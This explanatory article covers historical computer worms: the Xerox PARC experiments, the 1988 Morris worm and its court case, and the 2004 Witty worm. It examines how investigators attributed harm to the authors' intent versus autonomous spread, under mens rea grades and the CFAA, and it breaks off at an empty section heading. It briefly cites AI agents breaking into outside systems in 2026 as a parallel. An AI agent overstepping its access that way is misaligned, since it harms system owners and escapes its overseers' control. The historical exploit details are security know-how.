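# Computer worms that spread further than their authors intended, and what they show about attributing harm to an AI acting on its own

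## What a worm is, and the three questions its investigators face

A computer worm is a program that copies itself from machine to machine over a network without a person starting each copy. It usually spreads through a security flaw in widely used software. A running copy sends data that triggers the flaw on another machine, which then runs the program and looks for further machines. A virus also copies itself, but only after someone does something, such as opening an email attachment. Staniford, Paxson and Weaver (2002), in *How to Own the Internet in Your Spare Time*, distinguish viruses from worms by this need for user action and add that viruses tend to spread more slowly because of it.

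Besides the code that spreads it, a worm may carry a payload, which does something to the infected machine or with it. Code Red infected Microsoft web servers in July 2001. On each server it ran 99 parallel threads that attacked randomly generated internet addresses, and the payload of its most successful version aimed a flood of traffic at the White House website. Other payloads leave a back door for later use. A botnet is a group of hijacked machines that someone continues to control through another machine, called the command server. Whether a worm has a command server matters for blame, because each order sent to a botnet is a new human act, while a worm without one runs on rules that someone fixed before release.

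Several well-known worms, beginning with the Morris worm of 1988, spread further or did more harm than the people behind them seem to have wanted. Investigators had to work out how much of the harm to attribute to a person's choices and how much to the code running on its own. The same problem arose again in 2026, when AI agents (AI models that are given a goal and tools and choose their own steps) broke into outside systems.

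### Three separate questions

Attribution means determining who or what caused an incident and stating how confident that finding is. For a worm, this involves three questions: who wrote and released the code, what they intended it to do, and what it did on its own after its release. Answering one question does not answer the others. For example, someone can truthfully confess to writing a worm without knowing why it crashed the machines it reached.

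"Who" is more than one question, because the author who wrote the code may not be the operator who released or directs it. *Attribution of Malicious Cyber Incidents* distinguishes between tracing an attack to a machine, to the person at the keyboard, and to the party ultimately responsible. Which of these an investigator needs depends on the decision to be made. In a worm outbreak, the machine to find is patient zero, from which the worm was released. Investigators look at coding style, fragments shared with older programs, and the accounts behind the release, and they sometimes get a confession. Labels in the code are weak evidence. A worm from August 2001 contained a comment naming it "Code Red II" and attacked the same flaw as Code Red, but Staniford and colleagues report that the two had unrelated code.

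The program often contains evidence of what the operator wanted, too. A worm may check for a particular kind of machine before it runs its payload, or have a limit such as a stop date or a cap on copies. But code also contains mistakes, which can look deliberate. The first version of Code Red started its random number generator from a fixed seed, so every infected server worked through the same hundred lists of addresses and the worm never spread far. Someone who read only that version might have thought the narrow spread was intended. Staniford and colleagues call the fixed seed an apparent bug, and a nearly identical version that appeared six days later fixed the generator.

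Investigators establish what the code did by itself mostly from infection records and traffic. Autonomous spread means infections that follow from the code's own rules after release, with no further human command. Collateral spread means infections or damage outside the operator's intended targets, so measuring it requires some view of what those targets were. Anyone who monitors enough addresses can detect a worm that scans at random, and researchers keep blocks of unused addresses, called network telescopes, for this purpose. Payloads are harder to identify because they can stay inactive until a set date or other trigger, even after the worm's spread has been noticed. Months after the Nimda worm of September 2001, Staniford and colleagues could describe how it spread but could not rule out that it would one day do something else.

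### Intent and degrees of fault

Lawyers divide what somebody meant into grades. Most American courts now use grades from the Model Penal Code, a 1962 model statute that many states have drawn on. Foster (2021) sets out the code's definitions in *Mens Rea*, a report for the US Congress. The table shows them alongside an invented case in which a worm crashes a hospital's computers.

| Level of fault | State of mind about a result | The author of the hospital worm |
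|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Causing the result is the person's conscious object | Wrote the worm to crash the hospital's machines |
| Knowledge | The person is aware that the result is practically certain | Wanted only the files, but had seen in tests that copying them crashes the machine |
| Recklessness | The person consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk | Suspected that the code might crash some machines and released it anyway |
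| Negligence | The person should have been aware of such a risk and was not | Never tested the code and never thought about crashes |

For recklessness and negligence, the code also requires that the lapse be gross, compared with what a law-abiding or reasonable person would have done. The widest gap in the table is between knowledge and recklessness. *U.S. Supreme Court Cites Model Penal Code* (2021), from the American Law Institute (ALI), which produced the code, reports that Justice Elena Kagan made this division in *Borden v. United States* (2021). She grouped purpose and knowledge as deliberate choices to do harm, and recklessness and negligence as insufficient concern about a risk.

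The Model Penal Code also requires courts to assess fault separately for each element of an offence: the conduct, the surrounding circumstances and the result. This matters for worms because "did he intend it?" can refer to the release, the spread or the damage, and the answer can differ for each. If an author deliberately releases a worm, wanting it on a few dozen machines, and it reaches tens of thousands, he did not intend most of the spread. An author who wants his worm everywhere but believes it harmless intends all of the spread and none of the damage.

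Under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main United States statute against computer intrusion, these differences can change the maximum prison term for releasing the same worm and causing the same damage from one year to ten. In the current text, printed in govinfo's *Title 18*, anyone who knowingly transmits a program and intentionally causes damage with it faces up to ten years for a first offence if the harm passes one of several thresholds, such as damage to ten or more protected computers within a year. At the same threshold, the maximum is five years for someone who intentionally breaks into a computer and recklessly causes damage. It is one year if the break-in was intentional and resulted in damage and loss, and the prosecution need not prove any state of mind about the damage. "Damage" covers any impairment of a system's availability, so a crashed server counts even if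 no file is lost.

Negligence as such has little place in the statute. Victims may sue under it, but not over the negligent design of software.

### How fast a worm grows

An author's control over the spread depends on arithmetic that is easy to misjudge. Staniford and colleagues modelled Code Red with the logistic equation, long familiar from the study of epidemics. Let $I$ be the number of infected machines, $N$ the number of vulnerable ones, and $K$ the number of others that one infected machine infects per hour at the start, while nearly all of them are still clean. Then

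$$\frac{dI}{dt} = K I \left(1 - \frac{I}{N}\right)$$

The paper writes the same equation for the infected proportion, $a = I/N$. The term $K I$ is the growth that would occur if every target were clean. As the worm advances, more of its attempts land on machines that already have it, and the factor in brackets removes those. Starting from one machine, the solution is

$$I(t) = \frac{N}{1 + (N-1)e^{-Kt}}$$

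For Code Red's main outbreak, the fitted value of $K$ was about 1.8 per hour. At that rate, if 100,000 machines are vulnerable, 6 are infected after one hour and about 220 after three hours, still only about one in 450. Half are infected when $e^{Kt} = N - 1$, which happens at $t = \ln(99{,}999)/1.8$, or about 6.4 hours. Nine in ten are infected a little more than an hour later.

If the author notices after three hours that something is wrong, the 220 infected machines are already infecting new ones at a rate of nearly 400 an hour. He would have to clean machines at that rate just to keep the number level, but they belong to strangers and he probably does not have the machines' addresses. If he spends an hour thinking about it, 1,300 machines will be infected. Asking for help is slow too. In 2002, according to Staniford and colleagues, experts identified new worms mainly through informal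 email lists, which took hours at best. For practical purposes, the author cannot recall the code, so he has to build in a way to stop it before release, either as a limit or as a channel through which copies accept new instructions.

The same formula bears on what an author can be said to have intended. Someone who guessed that $K$ would be 0.5 would expect about 20 infected machines after six hours. If the true value is 1.8, there are about 33,000. A mistake by a factor of less than four in one parameter, which the author may never have written down, separates a contained experiment from a large outbreak. So a huge spread is poor evidence, taken alone, that anybody wanted a huge spread. (It may be decent evidence of recklessness, if the author understood that the growth was exponential.)

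Built-in limits can fail as well. Code Red was programmed to stop spreading at midnight, Universal Time, on the day of the main outbreak. Most copies did, but some infected servers had wrong clocks and kept the worm alive until 1 August, when its code allowed it to spread again and a second outbreak began. This time $K$ was only about 0.7. Because random scanning finds targets more slowly when there are fewer of them, Staniford and colleagues inferred that the number of vulnerable machines was a little under 40 per cent of what it had been in the first outbreak.

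The equation is an approximation that assumes targets are random, all machines are equally fast and nobody repairs anything during the outbreak. Staniford and colleagues fitted it to the rate of incoming probes at a single site, the Chemical Abstracts Service, reasoning that each infected machine has a fixed chance of hitting that site in any given interval. CAIDA, a research group that measures internet traffic, counted infected hosts from three data sources and found exponential growth between 11:00 and 16:30 Universal Time, which agreed reasonably well with the model. The counts departed from the model towards the top of the curve, where the midnight cut-off and the repair or isolation of hosts affected them.

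Code Red was also slow by later standards. According to lecture slides from ICIR, the Berkeley research centre where Paxson worked, the Slammer worm of 2003 infected more than 75,000 hosts in well under ten minutes, with the number doubling every 8.5 seconds at the peak. Growth then fell below the logistic curve because the network had no capacity left to carry the worm's traffic. Nearly all of the spread would have happened before an author who stepped away for fifteen minutes came back.

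### The Xerox PARC worm

Worms spread further than their authors intended before anyone used them as weapons. In *The "Worm" Programs*, Shoch and Hupp (1982) describe experiments at the Xerox Palo Alto Research Center (PARC), where more than 100 Alto computers shared a local network and many stood idle at night. They wanted programs that could gather idle machines, spread a large computation across them and release them when their users returned. They took the name from the "tapeworm" in a John Brunner novel. Earlier programs had already moved between computers. Shoch and Hupp credit B. Thomas of Bolt Beranek and Newman with Creeper, which moved from machine to machine on the Arpanet, the internet's forerunner, and R. Tomlinson with a version that sometimes copied itself. But the PARC programs were the first to be called worms, and the 1982 paper seems to be the earliest full account of one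 getting out of control.

To spread, a running copy of one of these worms, called a segment, sent a short message to another computer to check whether it was free. If it was, the segment sent a request for the machine to restart over the network and supplied its own program to load. No segment could take over a busy machine. The worms' designers also left out any code for writing to disks, so that a user who had left a disk in the drive ran no added risk.

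One night early in the experiments, the researchers left a small worm running on a few machines to test the mechanism. In the morning they found that dozens of computers had crashed. When someone restarted one, it briefly ran its usual memory test, then the worm loaded a copy onto it and the machine crashed again. Nobody could tell which machines still had running copies, and some of the possible ones were behind locked doors. The researchers had built in an emergency stop, a special packet that would make every copy quit. Sending it stopped the worm but left 100 crashed machines around the building.

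Who released the worm and what they wanted were never in doubt, since its authors were present and wrote openly about what happened. Yet even they could only guess at what the code had done overnight. Their best explanation was that a copy had been corrupted on its way between machines and could no longer start properly. Each newly recruited machine then crashed, leaving the worm still short of a segment, so it tried the next machine. They also found ways for a worm to grow without corruption. For example, if a fault cuts the network in two, each half of a two-segment worm treats the other as lost and recruits a replacement, so there are two worms when the link is restored. They later wrote a "worm watcher", a program that could shrink or shut down a worm that grew past set limits and that logged every change in its segments. They report that the log was invaluable for working out what had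 gone wrong and when.

The authors plainly acted without malice. They released the worm deliberately but intended only a small spread, and the crashes embarrassed them. Whether they were at fault in some lesser way is slightly harder to answer than it looks, because they had put in the emergency stop out of what they call an "ill-formed but very real concern" that something like this might happen. Awareness of a risk separates recklessness from negligence, so a safeguard can be evidence that its author foresaw the danger. That argument fails here because the worm took only machines that reported themselves free, it could not touch a disk, and the stop worked. This is far from gross disregard of an unjustifiable risk. The argument would be stronger against an author who built in a limit, had reason to doubt that it would hold, and released the worm onto other people's computers.

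## The Morris worm of 1988: a confessed author who did not intend the damage

Robert Tappan Morris, a first-year graduate student in computer science at Cornell University, came close to being that author. He wrote a worm with a built-in limit on its copies, weakened the limit on purpose, and on 2 November 1988 released the worm onto the internet, which then linked about 60,000 computers. Overnight it slowed or crashed machines at universities, military sites and medical research facilities around the United States. A jury convicted him, and his appeal turned largely on whether the government had to prove that he meant to cause the harm. The opinion in that appeal, the Second Circuit's *United States v. Morris* (1991), also gives a short account of what he was trying to do. (The Second Circuit is the federal appeals court whose territory includes New York.)

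According to the judges, Morris wanted to exploit flaws he had discovered to show that network security was inadequate. He designed the worm to reach many computers, use little of their processing time and escape notice. Unlike the worm at Xerox, it was therefore meant to spread widely. The damage came from many copies on the same machine, which he had not wanted.

### How the worm got in

Eugene Spafford, a computer scientist at Purdue University, studied three reconstructions of the worm that others had made from captured copies. He reports in *The Internet Worm Program* (1988) that the worm could infect only Sun 3 workstations and VAX machines running versions of Unix derived from Berkeley's.

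Two of its routes exploited faulty network services. Sendmail, which handled email, had a debugging option that let a message carry commands for the receiving machine to run, and many sites left this option switched on. The finger service, which gave out information about a machine's users, did not check the length of requests, so an overlong request could overwrite part of its memory and take control of the service. The worm also guessed passwords, starting with obvious choices such as the user's own name, then trying a built-in list of 432 words, and then the spelling dictionary stored on the machine. Finally, it exploited a feature that let users log in to a computer without a password from any other computer it listed as trusted.

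Whichever route worked, a short starter program fetched the rest of the worm from the machine that had launched the attack. Eichin and Rochlis were on the team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) that took the worm apart. In *With Microscope and Tweezers* (1989), they found that the starter also ran on some other makes of computer and slowed them down, although the main program could not run there. They found no payload. The worm did not destroy data or try to, and it left nothing behind to go off later.

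### The one-in-seven rule

Morris knew that several copies on one computer would make the worm easier to spot, slow the machine and eventually crash it. As the Second Circuit describes his design, the worm therefore queried each computer for an existing copy, and copied itself only if the answer was "no". But he worried that programmers would block the worm by making their machines falsely answer "yes", so he had it copy itself anyway every seventh time it received that answer. Switching a computer off killed any copy on it, and he expected routine shutdowns, which typically happened once every week or two, to clear away the surplus.

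Suppose a machine already has one copy and the worm probes it 70 more times. All 70 probes get a "yes", but every seventh one leaves a copy anyway, for a total of eleven copies. If ten probes arrive each week, this takes seven weeks, and the machine will have restarted several times by then. The real rate was far higher. *The Internet Worm Incident* (Spafford, 1991) includes a chronology in which a computer in the University of Chicago's physics department logged more than 225 attempts from Cornell machines between midnight and 7:30 in the morning. At that rate, about 30 an hour, 70 probes take two hours and twenty minutes.

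The extra copies then send out probes too. If 71 infected machines each run one copy and list one another's addresses, and every copy probes each of the other 70 machines once, every machine receives 70 probes and ends up with eleven copies. The ten new copies on each machine have no record of what the earlier ones did, so they probe every other machine again. Each machine receives 700 more probes and keeps 100 more copies.

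More generally, a copy that makes $n$ probes of already infected machines during its life leaves about $n/7$ lasting copies behind, so the number of copies stops growing only if $n$ is below seven. Morris was counting on copies living for up to a week or two, which allowed time for many probes. The code could also push $n$ higher, because a copy that ran for more than 12 hours wiped its list of infected machines and could start on them again. Whether one in seven was cautious or reckless therefore depended on $n$, which Morris had apparently guessed, much as the size of an outbreak depends on $K$.

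Real machines became overloaded well before they reached a hundred copies. Administrators measured this by "load average", roughly the number of programs waiting to run. A gateway computer's load average was normally below 10 at night. Princeton's main machine crashed at 68, and a gateway at the University of Utah reached 100 within about an hour of being infected.

### Faults in the check itself

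The judges' description differs a little from the code. In the reconstructions, a new copy looked for another one only after it had arrived and started running. With a probability of one in seven, it skipped the search and never took part in one again. Spafford calls these copies immortal. If 70 new copies arrive, about ten of them will be immortal on average, so the total is the same as before, give or take about three. But the other 60 also add to the machine's load, because it had to assemble and start each of them before the copy could detect that it was surplus.

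A copy that did search tried to connect to a resident copy on the same computer. If it succeeded, the two exchanged random numbers, and whether the sum was odd or even settled which of them should quit. Eichin and Rochlis found several ways for this to fail:

- If several copies reached a clean machine within about 5 to 20 seconds of one another, none found a resident copy. One became the resident that later arrivals could contact, and the others ran on, beyond the reach of any later check.
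- If several started while a resident copy was running, the first might win the toss against it. The rest had contacted the loser, which closed their connections, and they carried on as if nothing were there.
- On a slow or busy machine the exchange could run past its time limits, and the new copy then stayed.

A copy that lost the toss still collected its lists of machines and users, tried the obvious passwords, and tried ten words from its dictionary against every account before stopping.

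Nobody measured how much of the overload came from the deliberate one-in-seven rule and how much from these bugs. The split matters for judging Morris because he chose the rule knowing what multiple copies do to a machine, whereas the timing faults were mistakes he seems not to have noticed. Spafford thought the immortal copies were probably the primary cause. Eichin and Rochlis list the rule as one error among several and spend more time on the timing. The two causes may not be separable, because immortal copies slowed the machine, a slow machine made the check fail more often, and each failure added another copy that would not quit.

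### Finding the author

Morris released the worm from a computer at MIT to hide the fact that it came from Cornell, and for a few days investigators were unsure where it had started. Gene Myers of the National Computer Security Center, a US government body, found in Cornell's mail logs that someone had been testing the sendmail attack since 19 October. He also found that a copy of the worm started at Cornell just before 5:02 p.m. on 2 November and infected a second machine there about two minutes later. Paul Graham of Harvard told the *New York Times* that the worm had instead started at MIT's artificial intelligence laboratory, through a remote login from Cornell. The 5:02 run may have been a last test. The MIT machine's records could not settle the question, because it had been sending them to another computer that was down, and its list of logins was missing everything before Thursday,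 "perhaps deliberately" according to Eichin and Rochlis.

Disguising where the worm started did little to protect Morris, because the logs of the October tests pointed back to Cornell and other people knew what he had done.

When Morris saw how fast the worm was multiplying, he contacted Andy Sudduth, a friend at Harvard, to discuss a remedy. At 3:34 on Thursday morning, Sudduth posted an anonymous warning to a mailing list for network specialists, with three steps for stopping the worm. The advice was sound, but almost nobody received it in time, because a major mail relay was down for most of the crisis and many sites had shut off their email to keep the worm out. The copy that Eichin and Rochlis traced reached MIT at 5:59 on Saturday morning, about 50 hours after Sudduth sent it. (They say it was delayed at the relay for 20 hours, but the time stamps they print imply nearly 47.) Unlike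 the Xerox researchers, who had built an emergency stop into their worm, Morris had no way to stop his except by getting a message to strangers over the network it was clogging.

The warning was also evidence about its source, because one of its three steps dealt with the finger flaw, which no one investigating the worm had yet identified, as far as Eichin and Rochlis knew. They concluded that only the worm's originator could have known this by then. On Saturday, Sudduth acknowledged writing the message and said he had not wanted to answer questions about how he knew.

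On Friday evening John Markoff of the *New York Times* told Spafford that he had identified the author and confirmed the name with at least two independent sources. Saturday's paper named Morris, whose father was chief scientist of the National Computer Security Center. Federal officials later told Spafford that several people Morris had spoken to about the worm had given statements, that records from Cornell's computers showed early versions of the code being tested, and that they had copies of the code from his account.

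Cornell held its own inquiry, led by a six-member commission that included a law professor, two computer scientists and a lawyer from the university counsel's office. According to Tech Insider's *Cornell Panel Concludes Morris Responsible For Computer Worm*, the commission examined the files in Morris's account, computer science department documents, telephone records, press reports and other universities' technical analyses. It concluded that Morris alone had created the worm. Its report described the worm as neither the creation of a genius nor the act of a criminal, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Panel Gives Report on Computer Prank*. The university suspended Morris for at least a year.

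Morris declined to be interviewed by the commission, which could establish that he wrote the worm but not why. The Harvard Crimson's *Cornell Report Reviews Morris Computer Virus* quotes the members' best guess, that the worm may have been the "unfocused intellectual meanderings of a hacker completely absorbed with his creation". Morris admitted writing the worm when he testified at his trial in January 1990. Investigators had identified him more than a year earlier, so his confession was mainly useful as evidence of what he had been thinking.

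### What the code could show about intent

Spafford wrote his first analysis within weeks of the outbreak, before he had any statement from the author. The worm encrypted the text inside its program, deleted its files from disk, took the name of an ordinary Unix program and kept replacing its running process with a fresh one. From these features, Spafford confidently concluded that its author had designed it to infect as many machines as possible and to be hard to track and stop. He accepted that the author might have released it too early, but not that it was an accident.

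He also judged, "with some certainty", that the worm was benign in intent. It wrote to disk only to install itself, and it sent only copies of itself out of the machines it infected. He said this judgment held only if there was a single version of the worm, because an attacker could release a harmless version generally and a special one against a few chosen targets. Nobody had organised a comparison of the copies from different sites, so a second version could have gone unnoticed, although he thought it highly unlikely.

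It was harder to tell whether the author had foreseen the overload. Spafford reasoned that the author either did not understand how the program would propagate or did not care, and that the inclusion of a mechanism to limit growth pointed to a lack of understanding. The inference is reasonable but fairly weak. The program also let surplus copies keep working on passwords before they quit, which suggests that its author was willing to accept some duplication for a faster spread. From the code alone, Spafford guessed that the one-in-seven rule was a defence against fake copies set up to trick real ones into quitting. The facts in the appeal support his guess, so the code did reveal the reason for that choice.

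Other features of the worm were hard to explain. On about one infection in fifteen, it tried to send a single byte to a computer at Berkeley, but an error in the code prevented it from ever sending anything. The author may have planned to count infections from there or to throw suspicion on Berkeley. Spafford could not tell which, and he found no sign of a program there to receive the byte. The starter program had room to transfer 20 files but used only three, so its author may have planned a larger worm. The password-checking routine ran nine times faster than the standard Berkeley version and was much better written than the rest of the worm. Spafford thought that someone else had probably written it, though that is little help in identifying who released the worm.

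Spafford is more guarded in his later paper. He still finds no code intended to destroy data. He adds that the program had no mechanism to halt its spread and needed a complicated set of instructions to start, which makes an accidental release unlikely. But he considers it impossible to work out the real motive from the program and its effects, and he criticises people who defended Morris as a harmless experimenter without any statement from Morris. He does not rule out that Morris meant to clog the internet, partly because comments in the earlier code at Cornell, as the commission reported them, suggested "even more sinister possibilities". Compiled programs do not carry their author's comments, so nobody could have found these in the copies captured from the network.

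Spafford's caution about motive seems right, but prosecutors did not have to prove why Morris wanted to get into other people's computers, only that he meant to. The worm's code was good evidence of that intent, because it was written to guess passwords and could not have done so by mistake.

### Where the figure of 6,000 machines came from

Many accounts say the worm infected about 6,000 computers. The figure comes from an interview that a Boston television crew held at MIT on the Thursday evening with James Bruce, the vice president for information systems, and Jeff Schiller, who managed the campus network. They said the internet had 60,000 hosts, a number from a conference talk the month before, and estimated that the worm had infected 10 per cent of MIT's 2,000. Eichin and Rochlis, colleagues of both men, call the infection rate "a pure guess". Reporters applied it to all 60,000 hosts.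 Some wrote that as many as 6,000 machines might be infected, while others wrote that the worm had hit at least 6,000.

Even a careful count at MIT would have been a poor guide to other sites. Ohio State University had no infections, because all its known machines were of types the worm could not infect. At the research institute SRI, the worm infected a third to a half of more than 120 machines. According to a message from Stanford, it reached most of the campus's roughly 2,500 Unix computers. Spafford estimates that it infected less than 5 per cent of machines, which would mean fewer than 3,000, but he does not explain how he got that figure. If the Stanford message was accurate, that campus alone would account for over 40 per cent of his maximum.

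A network telescope would not have helped much in measuring the worm's spread, because the worm took most of its targets from lists on the machines it had infected. The MIT team watched a copy run and never saw it attack a randomly generated address. GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress, reported in 1989 that the worm had infected thousands of computers by the early morning of 3 November, and the evidence does not support a much more precise figure.

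Estimates of the cost were also uncertain. The appeal judges gave a range of $200 to more than $53,000 for each affected installation. A computer security industry association claimed a total of about $96 million, which the Cornell commission called "grossly exaggerated" and "self-serving".

### United States v. Morris

When GAO reported in June 1989, it warned that no federal statute specifically made releasing a virus a crime, so prosecutors would have to rely on other laws. They used the CFAA, in the form Congress had given it in 1986. Section 1030(a)(5)(A) then applied to anyone who "intentionally accesses a Federal interest computer without authorization" and by doing so damages information or prevents authorised use, causing losses of $1,000 or more within a year. ("Federal interest computer" was the act's name for the category of machines it protected.)

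The main dispute was whether "intentionally" applied to the second half of the provision as well as the first. Morris had plainly meant to get into other people's computers, but he argued that the government also had to prove he meant to stop people using their machines and cause a loss. The trial judge disagreed, and a jury convicted him.

On appeal, the government first argued that "intentionally" applied only to the access and not to the damage, because a comma separated the two phrases. The Second Circuit did not think a comma could decide the case, since courts had often applied such adverbs to later phrases regardless of punctuation. The judges therefore turned to the history of the text.

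Congress passed the first federal computer crime law in 1984. In that law, the predecessor of the provision used against Morris covered someone who *knowingly* accessed a computer without authorization and by means of that conduct *knowingly* used, modified or destroyed information, or prevented authorized use. In 1986 Congress changed "knowingly" to "intentionally" and wrote it only once, before the words about access. According to a Senate committee report, the stricter word was meant to protect people who open someone else's files by accident, which is a concern about access, not damage.

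The first of Morris's two replies drew on the same legislative record. The Senate report also said the new offence was aimed at those who "intentionally alter, damage, or destroy" other people's data, and a House report called it a "malicious damage" felony. The judges conceded that these phrases supported him, but regarded them as isolated remarks that could not outweigh the provision's wording, structure and purpose.

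The government had also pointed out that other parts of the act still stated a mental requirement twice, which suggested that Congress repeated it when it wanted it to apply twice. Morris's second reply was that those parts used two different requirements, such as "knowingly" for the access and "with intent" for what followed, so Congress had to write both, but it could write the word once where it wanted a single standard throughout. The judges agreed that this plausibly explained the other provisions, but they rejected the argument because Congress had used "knowingly" in both places in the 1984 text and had then removed the second one. They held that "intentionally" applied only to access, so the government did not have to prove that Morris intended any damage or loss.

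He also argued that he had at most exceeded his authorisation, which this provision did not punish, because he had accounts at Cornell, Harvard and Berkeley and could lawfully send mail and finger requests to other machines on the network. The judges answered that he had not used either service for anything related to its function, but had found holes in both that let him into other computers. They also quoted the trial judge, who accepted that inserting the first copy might only have exceeded Morris's authorised access, but pointed out that Morris had designed the worm to spread to computers where he had no account, partly by guessing passwords.

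That second part of the ruling matters for autonomous spread because Morris did not pick the machines in Utah or Princeton, or command the worm to enter them. The copies found them by following rules he had written. The opinion still treats their break-ins as his own unauthorised access, and this was not questioned on appeal. Designing the worm linked him to each machine it entered, even though he had misjudged how often copies would meet.

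The judges upheld the conviction. The offence carried up to five years in prison, but the trial court had instead put Morris on probation for three years, fined him $10,050 and ordered him to do 400 hours of community service and pay for his own supervision.

### How the statute now grades the damage

The ruling left the law with a single offence for intruders who damaged a system, whether deliberately or by mistake. In 1994 Congress rewrote section 1030(a)(5), replacing the text used against Morris with offences of transmitting harmful code, either with intent to cause damage or with reckless disregard of that risk. This left out intruders who did damage without intent or recklessness. The National Information Infrastructure Protection Act of 1996 covered them again and created the present three tiers of offence. Amendments in 2001 and 2008 rearranged the tiers, and the 2008 amendment also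 added a requirement of loss to the lowest one.

| Version | State of mind about the entry or transmission | State of mind about the damage |
|---|---|---|
| 1984, government computers only | Knowing access | Knowing |
| 1986, as applied to Morris | Intentional access | None required |
| 1994 | Knowing transmission | Intent or reckless disregard |
| Since 1996, tier A | Knowing transmission | Intent |
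| Since 1996, tier B | Intentional access | Recklessness |
| Since 1996, tier C | Intentional access | None required |

Tier C keeps the rule that the Second Circuit found in the 1986 text but lowers the maximum sentence. Morris faced up to five years in prison, whereas the same conduct would now carry up to one year for a first offence, unless the prosecution could prove more about his state of mind.

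It might well try for tier B, because Morris knew of a risk and chose to accept some of it. He had added the check because he knew that multiple copies could crash a computer, yet he overrode it one time in seven, released the worm onto thousands of strangers' machines and gave himself no way to stop it. His defence would be that he believed the surplus too small to matter, since shutdowns would keep clearing it. If he really believed that, he misjudged the size of the risk rather than consciously disregarding a substantial one, which is closer to negligence. The outcome would depend on whether he had ever considered how many times one machine would be probed, and what number he had in mind.

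Tier A does not seem to apply if "damage" means the crashes. But the statute also defines damage to include impairing the integrity of a system, and a prosecutor could argue that planting a hidden program on someone's computer impairs its integrity even if the program then behaves as its author hoped. On this argument, Morris intended damage to every machine he infected, and the crashes would matter only in measuring how much harm he had caused. The 1990 jury could convict without deciding what Morris had expected to happen to the machines, because the trial judge had ruled that intent applied only to access.

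## The Witty worm of 2004: telling the human act from the automatic spread

The Witty worm appeared on the evening of Friday 19 March 2004, Pacific time. Nobody has publicly named its author, whereas investigators of the Morris worm knew who wrote it and argued about what he had expected. But researchers reconstructed the behaviour of Witty's copies in much finer detail, which let them try to separate the act of releasing the worm from the spread that followed. Witty is useful mainly as an example of that method, because nothing shows that it spread further than its author wanted.

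### What the worm attacked

Witty infected machines through their security software. Several products from Internet Security Systems (ISS), including the BlackICE firewall, inspected incoming traffic for signs of attack. A flaw in how they read messages from the chat program ICQ let a single packet take over the machine, even if no program on it was waiting for such a message. *Analyzing the Attacker* (Weaver and Ellis, 2004) reports that another security company, eEye, discovered the flaw on 8 March, ISS released a corrected version the next day, and eEye published a description on 18 March. The worm appeared a day later.

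Each copy sent itself to 20,000 random addresses and then picked one of eight possible disks. If the machine had that disk, the copy overwrote a random block of about 64 kilobytes on it. It repeated this cycle until the machine crashed. In *The Spread of the Witty Worm*, Shannon and Moore (2004) used data from CAIDA's network telescope to estimate that Witty infected at most 12,000 machines. Half had stopped transmitting within twelve hours, and they believed this was mainly because the payload had crashed them. In *Witty once more*, a post on antivirus company F-Secure's blog, Mikko (2004) thought 12,000 was too low because the worm ruined some machines almost at once and firewalls hid others.

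Code that overwrites disks does not get into a worm by accident, so this damage was plainly deliberate, unlike the overload that Morris caused. The worm had no stop date, no limit on copies and no check for a particular victim. Judging by the code, the author wanted to damage every machine that ran the vulnerable software.

### Replaying a random number generator

Programs usually get their "random" numbers from a formula that turns each number into the next. Witty used

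$$X_{i+1} = (aX_i + b) \bmod m$$

where "mod $m$" means the remainder after division by $m$. In Witty, $a$ was 214,013, $b$ was 2,531,011 and $m$ was $2^{32}$. With these values the sequence passes through every whole number from 0 to $m-1$ before it repeats, and the formula also runs backwards. Anyone who learns one number can therefore work out all the others, and with them the order of addresses that a copy will try.

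A toy version with $a = 5$, $b = 3$ and $m = 16$ produces

0, 3, 2, 13, 4, 7, 6, 1, 8, 11, 10, 5, 12, 15, 14, 9

and then returns to 0. Witty's packets revealed only part of each number. The worm joined the top halves of two consecutive numbers to make an address, took the destination port from the top half of a third, and used part of a fourth to set the packet's length. In the toy, the top half of a number is the number divided by 4 and rounded down, which gives a digit from 0 to 3. Suppose each toy packet uses three numbers, and a telescope catches one with address digits 2 and 2 and port digit 1. The first number must be 8, 9, 10 or 11:

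| First number | Second number | Third number | Digits in the packet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 11 | 10 | 2, 2, 2 |
| 9 | 0 | 3 | 2, 0, 0 |
| 10 | 5 | 12 | 2, 1, 3 |
| 11 | 10 | 5 | 2, 2, 1 |

Only 11 fits, so the copy's previous packet used 6, 1 and 8, and its next will use 12, 15 and 14, whether or not the telescope recorded either.

Kumar, Paxson and Weaver (2005), in *Exploiting Underlying Structure for Detailed Reconstruction of an Internet-scale Event*, did this with the real worm. Each packet left 65,536 possibilities for the hidden half of its first number. On average about two of them fitted the second number, and only one ever fitted the third as well, so a single packet was enough. That mattered because CAIDA's telescope covered one address in 256, and at the height of the outbreak its full connection dropped nearly 30 per cent of the packets sent to it.

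They calculated how many packets a copy had sent between two observed packets from how far its generator had advanced, and used that count to estimate the speed of its connection. They could check the method against estimates from a second telescope, at the University of Wisconsin, which agreed closely for about 99 per cent of the machines that both telescopes had seen.

The toy also reproduces a bug in Witty. Its sixteen possible addresses run from 00 to 33, but the sequence never produces 01, 12, 23 or 30, and it produces 00, 11, 22 and 33 twice each. Witty likewise could never generate about 10 per cent of internet addresses and generated an equal number twice. Kumar and colleagues traced this to textbook advice that the top part of such numbers is more random, which the worm's author had followed where it did not apply. If the worm did not spread as its author intended, it probably spread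 less.

### Who infected whom

Each time the worm opened a disk, it restarted the generator from a new starting value, or seed, which was the number of milliseconds since the machine had been switched on. Kumar and colleagues had to find these seeds before they could list everything a machine had sent.

Researchers used the worm's attempts to damage disks to find the seeds of its random number sequences. Each packet used four random numbers, and choosing a disk used one more. If the disk did not exist, the worm continued without restarting the sequence, which left one extra number in it. These extra numbers came exactly 20,000 packets apart, so researchers could count back from them to narrow down where the sequence had begun. Hundreds or thousands of candidate seeds could remain. The true seeds were clock readings in milliseconds, so two seeds from restarts a minute apart had to differ by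 about 60,000, and wrong candidates did not fit this pattern.

With the seeds, Kumar and colleagues could reconstruct every packet that a machine had sent. When a newly infected machine appeared in the telescope's data, they looked for another infected machine that had sent a packet to its address in the previous ten seconds. The chance that two had done so was about 1 per cent, so a match probably identified the source. These links form a family tree. *Characterizing Internet Worm Infection Structure* (2010) puts patient zero at the root of such a tree, as generation 0, and calls it a forest if the worm starts from several machines at once. Kumar and colleagues showed that the links could be found but left reconstructing most of the tree to later work.

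### The machine that did not follow the sequence

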